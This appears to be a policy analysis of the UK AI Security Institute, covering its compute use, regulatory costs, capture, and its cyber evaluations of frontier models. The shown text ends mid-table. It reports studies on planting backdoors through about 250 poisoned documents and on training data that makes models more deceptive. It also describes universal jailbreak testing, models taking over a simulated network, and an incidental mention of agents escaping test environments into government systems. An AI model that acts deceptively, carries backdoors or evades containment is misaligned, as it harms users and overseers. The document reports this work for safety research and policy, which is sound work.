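The UK government promised "priority access" to the Bristol and Cambridge machines to AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, when it announced them in 2023. The 2025 roadmap replaced this general promise with dedicated capacity for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, each of which decides how to use its share.

AISI competes with other researchers more directly for computing time than for money. University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that in every call for applications, researchers and companies asked for more time on Isambard-AI than was available. When AISI uses an hour, someone else who wanted it probably goes without. The effect on other users depends on how many hours AISI uses, and neither the government nor the university has published a figure.

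AISI may need less public compute than its priority access suggests. Companies normally run their closed models on their own chips, so AISI can send thousands of test questions to a chatbot without using much public compute. It needs computing power of its own mainly to train experimental models and run open-weight ones.

The table below shows how much AISI's share of Isambard-AI might matter. The machine cost £225 million, and its 5,448 chips could supply 47.7 million chip-hours a year if they ran nonstop. One Bristol project, which teaches AI to understand human movement from video, has used 180,000 chip-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The AISI shares in the table are invented, and the last row assumes that the cancelled £500 million would have bought machines at Isambard-AI's price.

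| Case | Chip-hours a year | Equivalent number of video projects | Cost of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI uses 5% of Isambard-AI | 2.4 million | 13 | £11 million |
| AISI uses 10% | 4.8 million | 27 | £23 million |
| AISI uses 25% | 11.9 million | 66 | £56 million |
| AIRR funding cancelled in 2024 | 106 million | 589 | £500 million |

At 10 per cent, AISI would displace 27 sizeable projects, a real loss to the people who would have run them. But the cancelled £500 million could have bought more than two Isambards, which is more than twice the computing power academics would lose if AISI took every hour on the existing machine. Some of the money would have gone on electricity and staff, so the true gap is smaller, but even if only half had been spent on chips, it would have paid for more than one extra Isambard. Ministers have since promised to replace the money.

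If AISI's use of Isambard-AI is keeping academics off the machine, ministers could buy AISI its own chips and give its hours on the machine back to them. A tenth of Isambard-AI cost about £23 million, less than a fifth of the extra £120 million that AISI received in October 2026.

Academics also compete with companies for computing time. Prima Mente, for example, received a million chip-hours through the Sovereign AI Fund to study dementia, as much as five or six of the video projects combined. Ten awards of that size would use a fifth of the machine's capacity for a year. Yet the fund is part of the growth policy that critics of the safety focus wanted. Its companies may use the time very well, but a university group that fails to get a place loses just as much whether the chips go to a start-up or to AISI.

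Academics are still left with far more computing power than most had before. UKRI offered 2 million chip-hours in one open call, in blocks of 50,000 to 150,000, enough for 13 to 40 projects. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a later call, allowed up to 1.4 million chip-hours for a single project. A researcher with four chips, the typical number in the Brown survey, would have to run them continuously for 17 months to use 50,000 chip-hours, and for 40 years to use 1.4 million.

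Concern about safety may have helped to get AIRR built. Ministers were preparing for a summit on AI safety when they launched it, and they named the taskforce's work as one of its uses. The independent review that recommended the resource had appeared in March 2023, before the turn towards safety, so this does not prove that concern about safety secured the funding. But a fair account of AISI's effect on academic compute would count any chips that its needs helped to justify, as well as the hours it used.

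### The United States: cuts without a safety focus

The United States is a useful comparison because its government turned against the safety agenda. President Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and that June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a safety focus were the main threat to university research, American universities should have done better after these changes.

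The US administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, by 57 per cent in the 2026 financial year, from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion. The NSF had already ended more than 1,500 grants in 2025. The budget request treated AI as a priority, so AI research groups would have lost less than groups in most other fields, but they also depend on the NSF for fellowships and for research in mathematics and statistics.

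Congress rejected most of the proposed cut. The spending law of January 2026 gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, roughly 3 per cent less than the year before. Universities still had to plan for months without knowing whether the full cut would happen.

Shutting the American safety institute would have made almost no difference to American universities, because its budget was so small. Congress first funded it in 2024, with up to $10 million. The proposed cut to the NSF was more than 500 times that amount, and the much smaller cut that Congress approved was still about 30 times that amount.

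The comparison shows that a country that drops its safety focus will not automatically gain research capacity, because a government can put growth first and still try to cut billions from university research. Stanford HAI also found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in the last year alone. The comparison cannot show that a safety focus is harmless, because the administration had many reasons for wanting to cut science and AI safety was not one of them.

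### Safety research as university research

Computing time spent on safety is only partly lost to academic science, although the case against AISI's access assumes that all of it is. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that safety research was becoming more common in universities and that AISI would concentrate on work others were not doing. AISI's grants to universities pay for some of this research, and some of its chip-hours have gone to joint projects.

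One study involving the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic examined how many harmful documents someone would have to hide in a model's training text to plant a "backdoor", a secret trigger for bad behaviour. Many researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. The team trained models of different sizes on Isambard-AI and found that about 250 documents were enough across a wide range of sizes. Anyone who trains language models can use this result, and the team could not have reached it with a single small model.

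The research group Geodesic worked with AISI to test whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave badly. The researchers trained models from scratch on data that included invented news, fiction and research articles. Models trained on examples of deceptive AI became more deceptive, while those trained on examples of helpful AI improved, even when the helpful examples made up only 0.1 per cent of the training data. OpenAI later used Geodesic's data in its own experiments.

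Academics with modest hardware can also contribute to safety research. In the Brown survey, 57 per cent of respondents used their chips to analyse models, which is how researchers look for hidden flaws. They can do much of this work on small open-weight models, but the results may not hold for frontier models. Public supercomputers help most by letting academics check whether those results hold.

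Safety makes up only a small part of AI research, about 2 per cent of papers according to a 2024 estimate by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. The figure depends on what counts as safety, since a paper on making medical software reliable might or might not be included, and safety research has probably grown since. Even if the true share were three times as high, about 94 per cent of AI papers would be about something else.

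A small share of papers could still use a large share of the chips, because training models from scratch takes far more compute than writing a theoretical paper. A study of poisoned training data also doesn't help a chemist who needed the same chip-hours to search for new materials. The government could settle much of this dispute by publishing each year how many chip-hours AISI used and how many of them it shared with universities.

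## How safety policy reaches companies

Safety policy reaches companies mainly through rules, since most companies do not depend on the public supercomputers that AISI shares with universities. Rules can cost money, cause delay or favour large rivals. Safety policy can also reach companies through their customers, who may buy more AI if they trust it. Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety in early December 2026, so most of the evidence on costs comes from other kinds of regulation or from other countries.

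### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Part of the cost of complying with a rule is the same whatever the size of the firm. If a safety report takes £100,000 of staff time, it costs a company with £1 million of sales 10 per cent of that revenue, and a company with £1 billion of sales 0.01 per cent. This matters in Britain because most of its AI companies are tiny. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited a government count of about 3,170 AI companies, of which 60 per cent were micro-businesses (fewer than ten employees) and only 4 per cent were large.

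Governments often exempt small firms for this reason, but an exemption gives firms an incentive to stay small. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) measured this effect in France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A 2019 draft of the study used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a Washington technology think tank.

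The economists used patents to measure innovation and found that the share of innovative firms dropped sharply just below 50 employees. That pattern alone proves little because firms near the threshold may differ from others in many ways, so the economists also looked at firms whose export markets had grown for reasons outside their control. Firms generally innovated more when this happened, but those just below the threshold responded much less, as one would expect if they were trying not to grow.

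Aghion and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole economy to these data. They estimated that the rules worked like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Most of the loss came from firms innovating less once they reached a certain size. The rules reduced only incremental patents, apparently because a firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway aimed for an innovation big enough to justify the cost of the rules. Because the model treats the rules as a tax, it leaves out what employees gained from them.

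Other economists have reached different results. Aghion and colleagues cite one study which found that stronger job protection in American states increased innovation. They also cite a comparison of countries which found that strict labour laws reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, the opposite of the French result.

The French mechanism could apply to frontier safety rules, but the 5.7 per cent figure is a poor guide to their cost. The labour laws affect any business that might grow past 50 people, whereas a frontier safety law would cover only the developers of the most capable models. Its threshold would probably be the amount of computing used in training, so a developer might stop training just short of it, as French firms stop hiring at 49. But Britain produced only one notable AI model in 2025, so very few British firms are likely to be near the threshold. The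 French result would be much more relevant if ministers set the threshold low enough to include start-ups that adapt other companies' models.

### Delay and uncertainty

Investors may also hold back because they do not know what a rule will require. The EU adopted a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. In a well-known study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. They measured how much more European deals fell than American ones, so that a worldwide boom or slump would largely cancel out.

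After GDPR enforcement began, the monthly number of deals for EU ventures fell 26.1 per cent relative to American ventures, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31 per cent for ventures that relied heavily on data and 34 per cent for early-stage deals. The effect was largest in the first six months, and part of it lasted through the next six. The researchers suggested that the causes included compliance costs and uncertainty, because authorities in different member states might enforce the law differently and investors could not tell what those authorities would accept.

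A comparison between two regions can exaggerate a loss if money moves from one to the other. If an investor drops a deal in Berlin and makes one in Boston instead, the gap widens by two deals, although Europe has lost only one. The researchers found a similar fall relative to the rest of the world, which makes this double counting less of a problem. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) later found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors had made fewer deals in the EU and moved towards ventures closer to home. These investors partly made up for the fall by joining deals that European investors led.

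The size of the GDPR effect is also a poor guide to frontier safety rules, because the GDPR applies to almost any business that holds personal data about people in the EU. The finding about uncertainty is more useful, because British ministers have left companies unsure for years about what rules to expect. In November 2024, Lord Vallance promised binding requirements for the leading developers. In July 2026, Kanishka Narayan told MPs that a statute might help at some point but that voluntary testing was already working. In a letter to an MP on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". What a law should address is also unsettled. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

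This uncertainty may have reduced investment in British companies, but probably not by much. The GDPR had considerably smaller effects in the two years between its adoption and its enforcement than afterward, even though investors could already read the text. A British law that nobody had drafted should have worried investors even less.

A lack of rules can deter investment too. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that Britain had no regulatory framework for autonomous ships. McDougall hoped to attract investors through "sandboxes", which let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Karim Palant of UK Private Capital, a trade body for investors, had told the same committee in April that the financial regulator's sandbox created a real opportunity for British financial technology firms ten years earlier.

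### Regulatory capture

Large developers might use safety rules to keep rivals out. If every developer had to pass an expensive test before releasing a model, Google could pay for it more easily than a start-up that gives its model away. The Lords committee thought this could happen through lobbying. It could also happen without bad intent, if officials who lack technical knowledge rely on a few industry experts and come to share their outlook.

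Several witnesses gave the committee similar warnings. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said large AI companies must not become a "government-protected cartel" because of speculative claims about risk. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that these companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a developer of open models, said weak competition policy had already left the world with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers. The committee also noted reports that large technology firms were paying the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI policy.

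Google and Microsoft told the committee that they generally supported open technology, but that powerful openly available models needed more guardrails. Both companies sell access to closed models, so the rules they favoured would have restricted their competitors. Andreessen Horowitz and Stability AI had commercial reasons to argue the opposite. These interests do not show who was right, because a company can profit from a rule it proposes and still be right about the danger. The committee agreed with one side that models released without guardrails could pose credible risks, and with the other that a market with only closed models could concentrate power and create single points of failure.

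The committee looked closely at Ian Hogarth, who had invested extensively in AI businesses before the government put him in charge of the taskforce that became AISI. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The committee said there was no suggestion that these investments were linked to the later change in policy. But it criticised the department for setting no deadline to confirm that Hogarth had dealt with the conflicts, and for publishing too little about how he dealt with them.

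The committee's proposed remedies were practical:

- measure how new policies and standards affect competition;
- have people inside and outside government challenge policy proposals systematically;
- give officials more technical training;
- publish proposed technical standards for consultation;
- confirm publicly, within six months of a senior appointment, that the person's conflicts of interest have been dealt with;
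- make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy.

When members asked for stronger safeguards, Viscount Camrose did not offer any and spoke instead of removing barriers for smaller companies. According to Computer Weekly, Baroness Stowell wrote in May 2024 that safeguards must "go beyond declaring interests" and that even an unfounded impression of closeness to technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

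This evidence shows that large developers had the motive and opportunity to shape safety rules, but not that they did so. Britain had no frontier safety law for them to capture. Their influence could also lead to too little regulation, since voluntary testing suits a developer that wants to avoid compulsory tests. In April 2026, after Neil Lawrence had complained to MPs about large technology companies' influence on ministers, one MP mentioned reports that the competition regulator was being lenient with these companies. Simon Menashy, a partner at the start-up investor MMC Ventures, had no strong view on that but said that start-ups had little say.

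A rule with a high compute threshold would be hard to use against small rivals, because it would apply only to developers that can already afford very large training runs. Open-weight models are the difficult case. Small companies can build products on them cheaply, and Lawrence told the Lords committee that open-source software had once enabled Google to compete with Microsoft. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a strict rule could prevent harm and also protect sellers of closed models from competition.

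### The EU AI Act

The EU went much further than Britain. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce any severe risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

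Most published cost estimates concern the high-risk systems. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that, for a typical system worth about €170,000, a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on checks. Together these come to 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. A company without a quality-management system would pay much more at the start. Researchers working for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which is at least 19 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells €1 million a year.

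The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. Some of the researchers behind the Commission's figures objected that the estimate applied the cost of the high-risk rules to all AI spending, although the rules would cover only a small part of it.

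The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. In 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed to wait until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. They also extended some of the concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. This helps those firms, but companies above the new size threshold still don't qualify.

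Because of the delay, nobody can yet have measured how the high-risk rules affect companies once they apply. The GDPR results suggest that most of any fall in investment would come after December 2027. Companies that prepared for the original date may have spent money that slower competitors saved, which is another cost of unstable rules.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the postponement left its main duties in place. It is the closest equivalent to the law that British MPs want. Its requirements for the most powerful models apply to only a few developers, most of them outside Europe, so any effect on European companies in general would be hard to detect. Critics who cite the Act as a warning against frontier safety law are mostly citing the estimated cost of other rules, such as those for recruitment software.

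### What British companies blame

Britain's 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, who were to follow five general principles with no legal force. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that AI developers had to obey existing laws, such as those on privacy and equality, and that regulators mostly checked compliance after release. The Lords committee warned that a narrow focus on safety could leave Britain behind. Tech Monitor reported that this surprised people in the industry because they already regarded the British government as relatively hands-off.

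Britain had no frontier safety law, so such a law cannot explain the difficulties of British AI companies. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) hearings point to other explanations, mainly the supply of funding for companies that have outgrown their first investors. Menashy gave Britain ten out of ten for talent and seven out of ten for early-stage funding, with the funding score falling quickly as companies grow. About 85 per cent of growth-stage funding came from abroad. Palant said that when a company needed around £50 million, foreign funds made almost 95 per cent of the investments.

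Palant traced this to pensions. Foreign pension savers supplied about 22 per cent of all investment in British venture and growth capital, while British pension savers supplied between 1 and 1.5 per cent. British pension funds compete to charge employers the lowest fees, and investments in young companies are expensive to manage. Under the Mansion House compact, pension funds aim to put 5 per cent of their money into private British investments by 2030. Phill Robinson, who chairs Boardwave, a network of software company leaders, said the funds had reached 0.6 per cent.

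Menashy said that the most promising 5 per cent of growing AI companies could raise almost unlimited amounts of money. Foreign money is not a problem in itself, but Britain loses when an American investor asks the founder to move the company to the United States, which Robinson said often happened. Robinson also said that a good American software company takes about ten years to reach $100 million in annual revenue, compared with 15 for a British one, partly because the American company starts with a much larger home market.

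Menashy complained that tax and immigration officials make matters worse. A company that expands into America may lose tax relief that its investors received years earlier, or no longer qualify for certain visas, because officials now regard it as American.

Government purchasing may matter as much as investment. The public sector spends about £20 billion a year on technology, and Robinson said nearly 90 per cent of it goes on American products. If public bodies moved 5 per cent of the total to British suppliers, those companies would gain £1 billion a year in sales, more than 16 times AISI's planned annual budget.

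These witnesses had interests of their own, since investors would benefit from more pension money and the tax relief that Palant requested, and software companies from a preference for British suppliers. Their percentages also measure different things, so they do not give one precise figure for the gap. But McDougall, speaking for the government, agreed that the shortage of investment was greatest when companies tried to scale up. Witnesses mentioned regulation, including overlapping regulators and limits on pension fees, but these have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

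Energy is another constraint. Palant called its cost "huge", and Robinson thought Britain should not try to compete in frontier AI because computing was too expensive and power too scarce. Narayan told MPs that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, while Britain had built very little. AISI did not cause these problems, and closing it would not lower energy costs.

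Copyright is another obstacle, and Narayan cited it as a reason not to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese. It is a weaker barrier than the minister suggested, because the law does not ban training. Developers need permission to copy protected material for training, and risk a civil lawsuit if they copy it without permission. The British courts have not settled the matter. Getty Images accused Stability AI of copying its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

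If copyright law does keep model developers away, regulation is reducing Britain's capacity to some extent, but copyright law protects writers and artists and is not a safety measure. Ministers could relax it or strengthen AISI independently of each other.

### Testing, trust and adoption

Safety work could also help companies, if Camrose was right that people will not adopt AI they have no reason to trust. Narayan made the same argument to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. A safety test will increase sales only if it addresses the worry that was holding customers back, and they hear about the result and believe it.

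Surveys offer some support for this idea. Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses told the Business and Trade Committee in June 2026 that up to 55 per cent of small firms used AI, and that 27 per cent were concerned about using it securely, ethically and responsibly. He said these concerns kept firms from using AI in more parts of their business. David Spence of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, wanted companies to know that someone had checked a tool before they bought it. McDougall said businesses were using AI widely but not deeply, partly because they were unsure how far to trust it.

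However, people evidently use some products that they distrust. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition told the same hearing that about half of the British population used AI, even though public attitudes to it were "taking a bit of a nosedive". Many companies also have more basic problems. Palant cited government research in which the main barriers included not knowing what to use AI for, cost, and fear of trouble with regulators.

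The surveys are hard to compare. Palant quoted government research that found only about one in six businesses had adopted AI, far below Wilson's figure for small firms. Wilson reported an average productivity gain of 11 per cent among small firms, but Spence cited a government survey in which three-quarters of the businesses using AI reported a gain of 50 per cent. These productivity figures are companies' own estimates, and at least one set must be badly wrong.

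If a trusted certificate persuaded a third of the worried firms to start using AI, and each gained Wilson's 11 per cent in productivity, average productivity among small firms would rise by about 1 per cent. That would be a useful gain, but the estimate is generous because some of the worried firms already use AI. A proper test would offer the same AI tool to two randomly chosen groups of companies, provide an independent certificate to only one group, and compare how many companies in each were using the tool a year later.

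Better frontier testing might not address these worries. Wilson described a fashion business that gave up on using AI to design T-shirts because it could not tell who would own the designs. AISI's tests for biological weapons and hacking do not resolve that question. They could still help companies, including the fashion business, by preventing an incident that frightens customers away from AI, but resolving most companies' everyday doubts would require clearer law and ordinary product checks.

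### The market for assurance

The industry that sells those checks, AI assurance, already adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is roughly £80,000 for each of its 12,500 jobs.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report a government calculation that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies, and cite a forecast of up to $276 billion for the world market that year. In November 2024 the government had forecast about £6.5 billion for Britain by 2035. To grow from £1 billion in 2024 to £20 billion in 2030, the industry would have to expand by about 65 per cent a year. At today's output per job it would need 250,000 workers, nearly three times the number now in AI-related jobs at British companies. AI may raise output per worker a great deal, but £20 billion by 2030 is better treated as an ambition than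 as a likely result.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, said that Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance. This claim relied on Dame Wendy Hall's evidence from April, which is informed opinion rather than a study of what foreign customers would buy. Hall had pointed to AISI and a new centre for AI measurement at the National Physical Laboratory.

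Demand for assurance will depend partly on regulation, because companies buy more checks when a law or a customer requires them. The delay to the EU's high-risk rules therefore probably postponed some of the demand British firms were hoping for. Palant thought Britain's understanding of EU regulation gave its technology companies an advantage, and assurance firms could benefit too.

The British government could create demand for AI assurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify firms that can meet them. They also point to an £11 million government fund for new assurance technology, but public purchasing would probably do more, since the fund equals only about 1 per cent of what the assurance industry adds to the economy each year.

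Assurance firms can also capture regulation. They profit from compulsory testing whether or not it makes anyone safer, and those that depend on developers for income may hesitate to fail their products. The Lords committee's proposals to measure effects on competition and consult on standards would be as useful against capture by these firms as against capture by developers.

### Safety without a slowdown, or guardrails for growth

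Daniel Castro argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (September 2026) that governments should invest in safety without slowing AI down. He supported testing for dangerous abilities, better containment and monitoring, stronger cyber security and research on how models work, but rejected calls for a pause. He saw no factual basis for estimates such as that of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

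Castro reasoned that extinction requires five things to happen in turn. AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire aims that conflict with ours, and gain enough freedom and resources to act. People would then have to miss the danger or fail to contain it, and the system would have to overcome every remaining obstacle. Castro is right that researchers have demonstrated only parts of this sequence, but a long sequence does not guarantee a small probability. If each step had a 63 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all five would be about 10 per cent.

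Castro's argument about tools applies more directly to companies. More capable AI can find security flaws and help researchers test safeguards, so holding it back would also hold back some of the tools for making it safe. The strength of this argument depends on whether AI improves faster at defence than at attack, and Castro does not claim to know that it will.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted binding safeguards on AI, including a power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model, because it was concerned about growth. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, which at the upper end would be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. The MPs argued that Britain would not get the full benefit unless people trusted AI, and that agents which had escaped from test environments and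 entered government systems had already damaged that trust.

The MPs based this argument on incidents that had already happened, so Castro's doubts about extinction do not rebut it. The argument is weakest where it links trust to growth. The OECD figures are estimates of what AI could add to productivity. They do not show how much of that gain depends on new safety laws, and neither do the surveys of small firms.

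The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Both support testing, and a power to stop one dangerous model is much narrower than a general pause. They differ on who should decide when a test finds a serious problem and the developer still wants to release the model. A voluntary system leaves that decision to the developer, whereas the MPs want the government to be able to make it. The benefits of that power could outweigh its drawbacks even if it did nothing for growth.

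The direct cost of a frontier safety law would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers, since they build most of the leading models. British companies could still suffer if those developers released models later in Britain to avoid its rules. Meta did something similar in 2023, when it launched its social network Threads in the EU five months after Britain and the United States. The investors who spoke to MPs thought Britain's best prospects lay in applying AI to fields such as finance and medicine. A start-up that does this with a foreign model would pay nothing to comply with the law, but it could lose customers to an American competitor that got the new model months earlier.

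## The case for security evaluation after rapid advances

A frontier safety law could make British start-ups wait for the newest foreign models, and AISI already uses people and chips that others want. AISI's supporters think these drawbacks are worth accepting because frontier AI can become dangerous faster than governments normally act. Ian Hogarth made this argument to the Communications and Digital Select Committee in September 2023, when he chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI two months later.

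Hogarth said the taskforce's core objective was "state capacity". Companies had led AI research for a decade, and some of the best scientists had left universities to join or found them, so the government had few people who could judge what the companies were building. When Hogarth arrived at the science department, he found one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a doctorate to become a special adviser. Developers had earnestly tried to test their own models, but Hogarth thought the state could not keep relying on companies "marking their own homework".

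Baroness Harding asked whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities for Britain. Hogarth called this "a sequencing challenge" and said the taskforce would start with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which experts were already warning about, and build up its other work in parallel. He gave the example of WannaCry, a cyberattack that disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and caused £90 million of damage, as much as AISI costs in 18 months at £60 million a year.

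AISI has since measured how quickly AI is getting better at hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, the tasks become 2.8 times as long in one year and eight times as long in two. At the faster rate, they become 5.9 times as long in one year and 34 times as long in two. If a government needs two years to draft, pass and start enforcing a law, the two-year figures show how much longer the tasks would become in that time. AISI does not claim that the trend will continue, but the next two leading models it reported on were well above it.

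Jean Innes compared AI with in vitro fertilisation in evidence to the Lords committee. Doctors first succeeded with IVF in 1978, and Parliament passed a law on it in 1990, after a long public inquiry. "We do not have 12 years," Innes said of AI.

Mistakes about security can also be harder to correct than mistakes about capacity. A country that buys a supercomputer a year late loses a year of research, and some scientists may leave for good. But if a country learns a year late that anyone can download a model capable of attacking hospitals, it cannot take back the copies people already have. Governments therefore have a reason to test first, even if they think a disaster is unlikely.

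This is a good argument for starting tests early, but not for neglecting everything else. Hogarth defended the narrow focus by saying that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing", and he promised to build the other work in parallel. But ministers soon moved the taskforce's mission on British capability and adoption back to the department. Harding noted that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Neil Lawrence accepted that security was a real issue but wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the work. He also warned that a central group of experts can learn new technology quickly but struggles to pass on what it knows to the rest of an organisation.

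### How a security evaluation works

An evaluation by AISI runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer lets AISI use the model, ideally before release. It may switch off the safeguards that block dangerous requests, so that testers can measure everything the model is able to do.
2. AISI chooses a threat, such as hacking or help with a biological weapon. It can consult intelligence and defence agencies, which know about threats that they cannot discuss in public.
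3. Engineers turn the threat into tasks with a clear result, for example finding a hidden piece of data on a computer network.
4. The testers run the model on each task several times and compare its success with what people can do.
5. AISI tells the developer about weaknesses, and ministers and security agencies about the wider danger. It also publishes some results.
6. The developer may strengthen its safeguards, officials may advise hospitals and companies to improve their defences, and AISI builds harder tests.

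Ministers can use a model's score more easily when it is compared with what people can do. AISI uses 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks to compare new models with older ones. Eighteen suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 suit a person with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a person with three to ten years', and eight need an expert with more than ten. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its short tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. From these times it could estimate, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that length doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach an hour in about nine months.

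Results also depend on how long testers let a model work, which they measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates the trend. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a trend.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered the model so dangerous that the company began an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on short expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

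Real attacks involve many steps in a row, so AISI had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts inside the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation based on industrial equipment.

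Ten attempts is a small sample, so with three successes the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. When AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, the model succeeded in six of ten attempts. But even if both versions had a true success rate of 50 per cent, their results would differ by at least that much in about 26 per cent of such comparisons. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished the industrial simulation, in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had not announced a new model between the two tests, so a government that tests models only when they are launched can miss an advance.

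AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences, because the simulation had no security staff responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It advised companies to install updates promptly, control access and keep proper logs. Companies should already have been doing this, but the evaluation gave them a reason to do it sooner.

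Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results support this, since GPT-5.5 also completed the company network in three of ten attempts. But if two companies had reached this level, the advance was more widespread than Anthropic's announcement suggested, and defenders had more to worry about. The government could settle such a dispute because it had AISI's test results and did not have to rely on a company's marketing or its critics' suspicions.

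### Findings since 2023

AISI's staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering chemistry and biology as well as hacking. They also test safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

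Developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The evidence that AISI improves safeguards is weaker than the evidence that it measures them. Companies have their own security teams and reasons to prevent misuse, and nobody has compared models that AISI tested with similar models that it did not, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to AISI.

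Its findings about open-weight models may be more useful to British policy, because nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

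In July 2026, soon after the previous test, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

| Model | Released or announced | Average steps out of 32 | Takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
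| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
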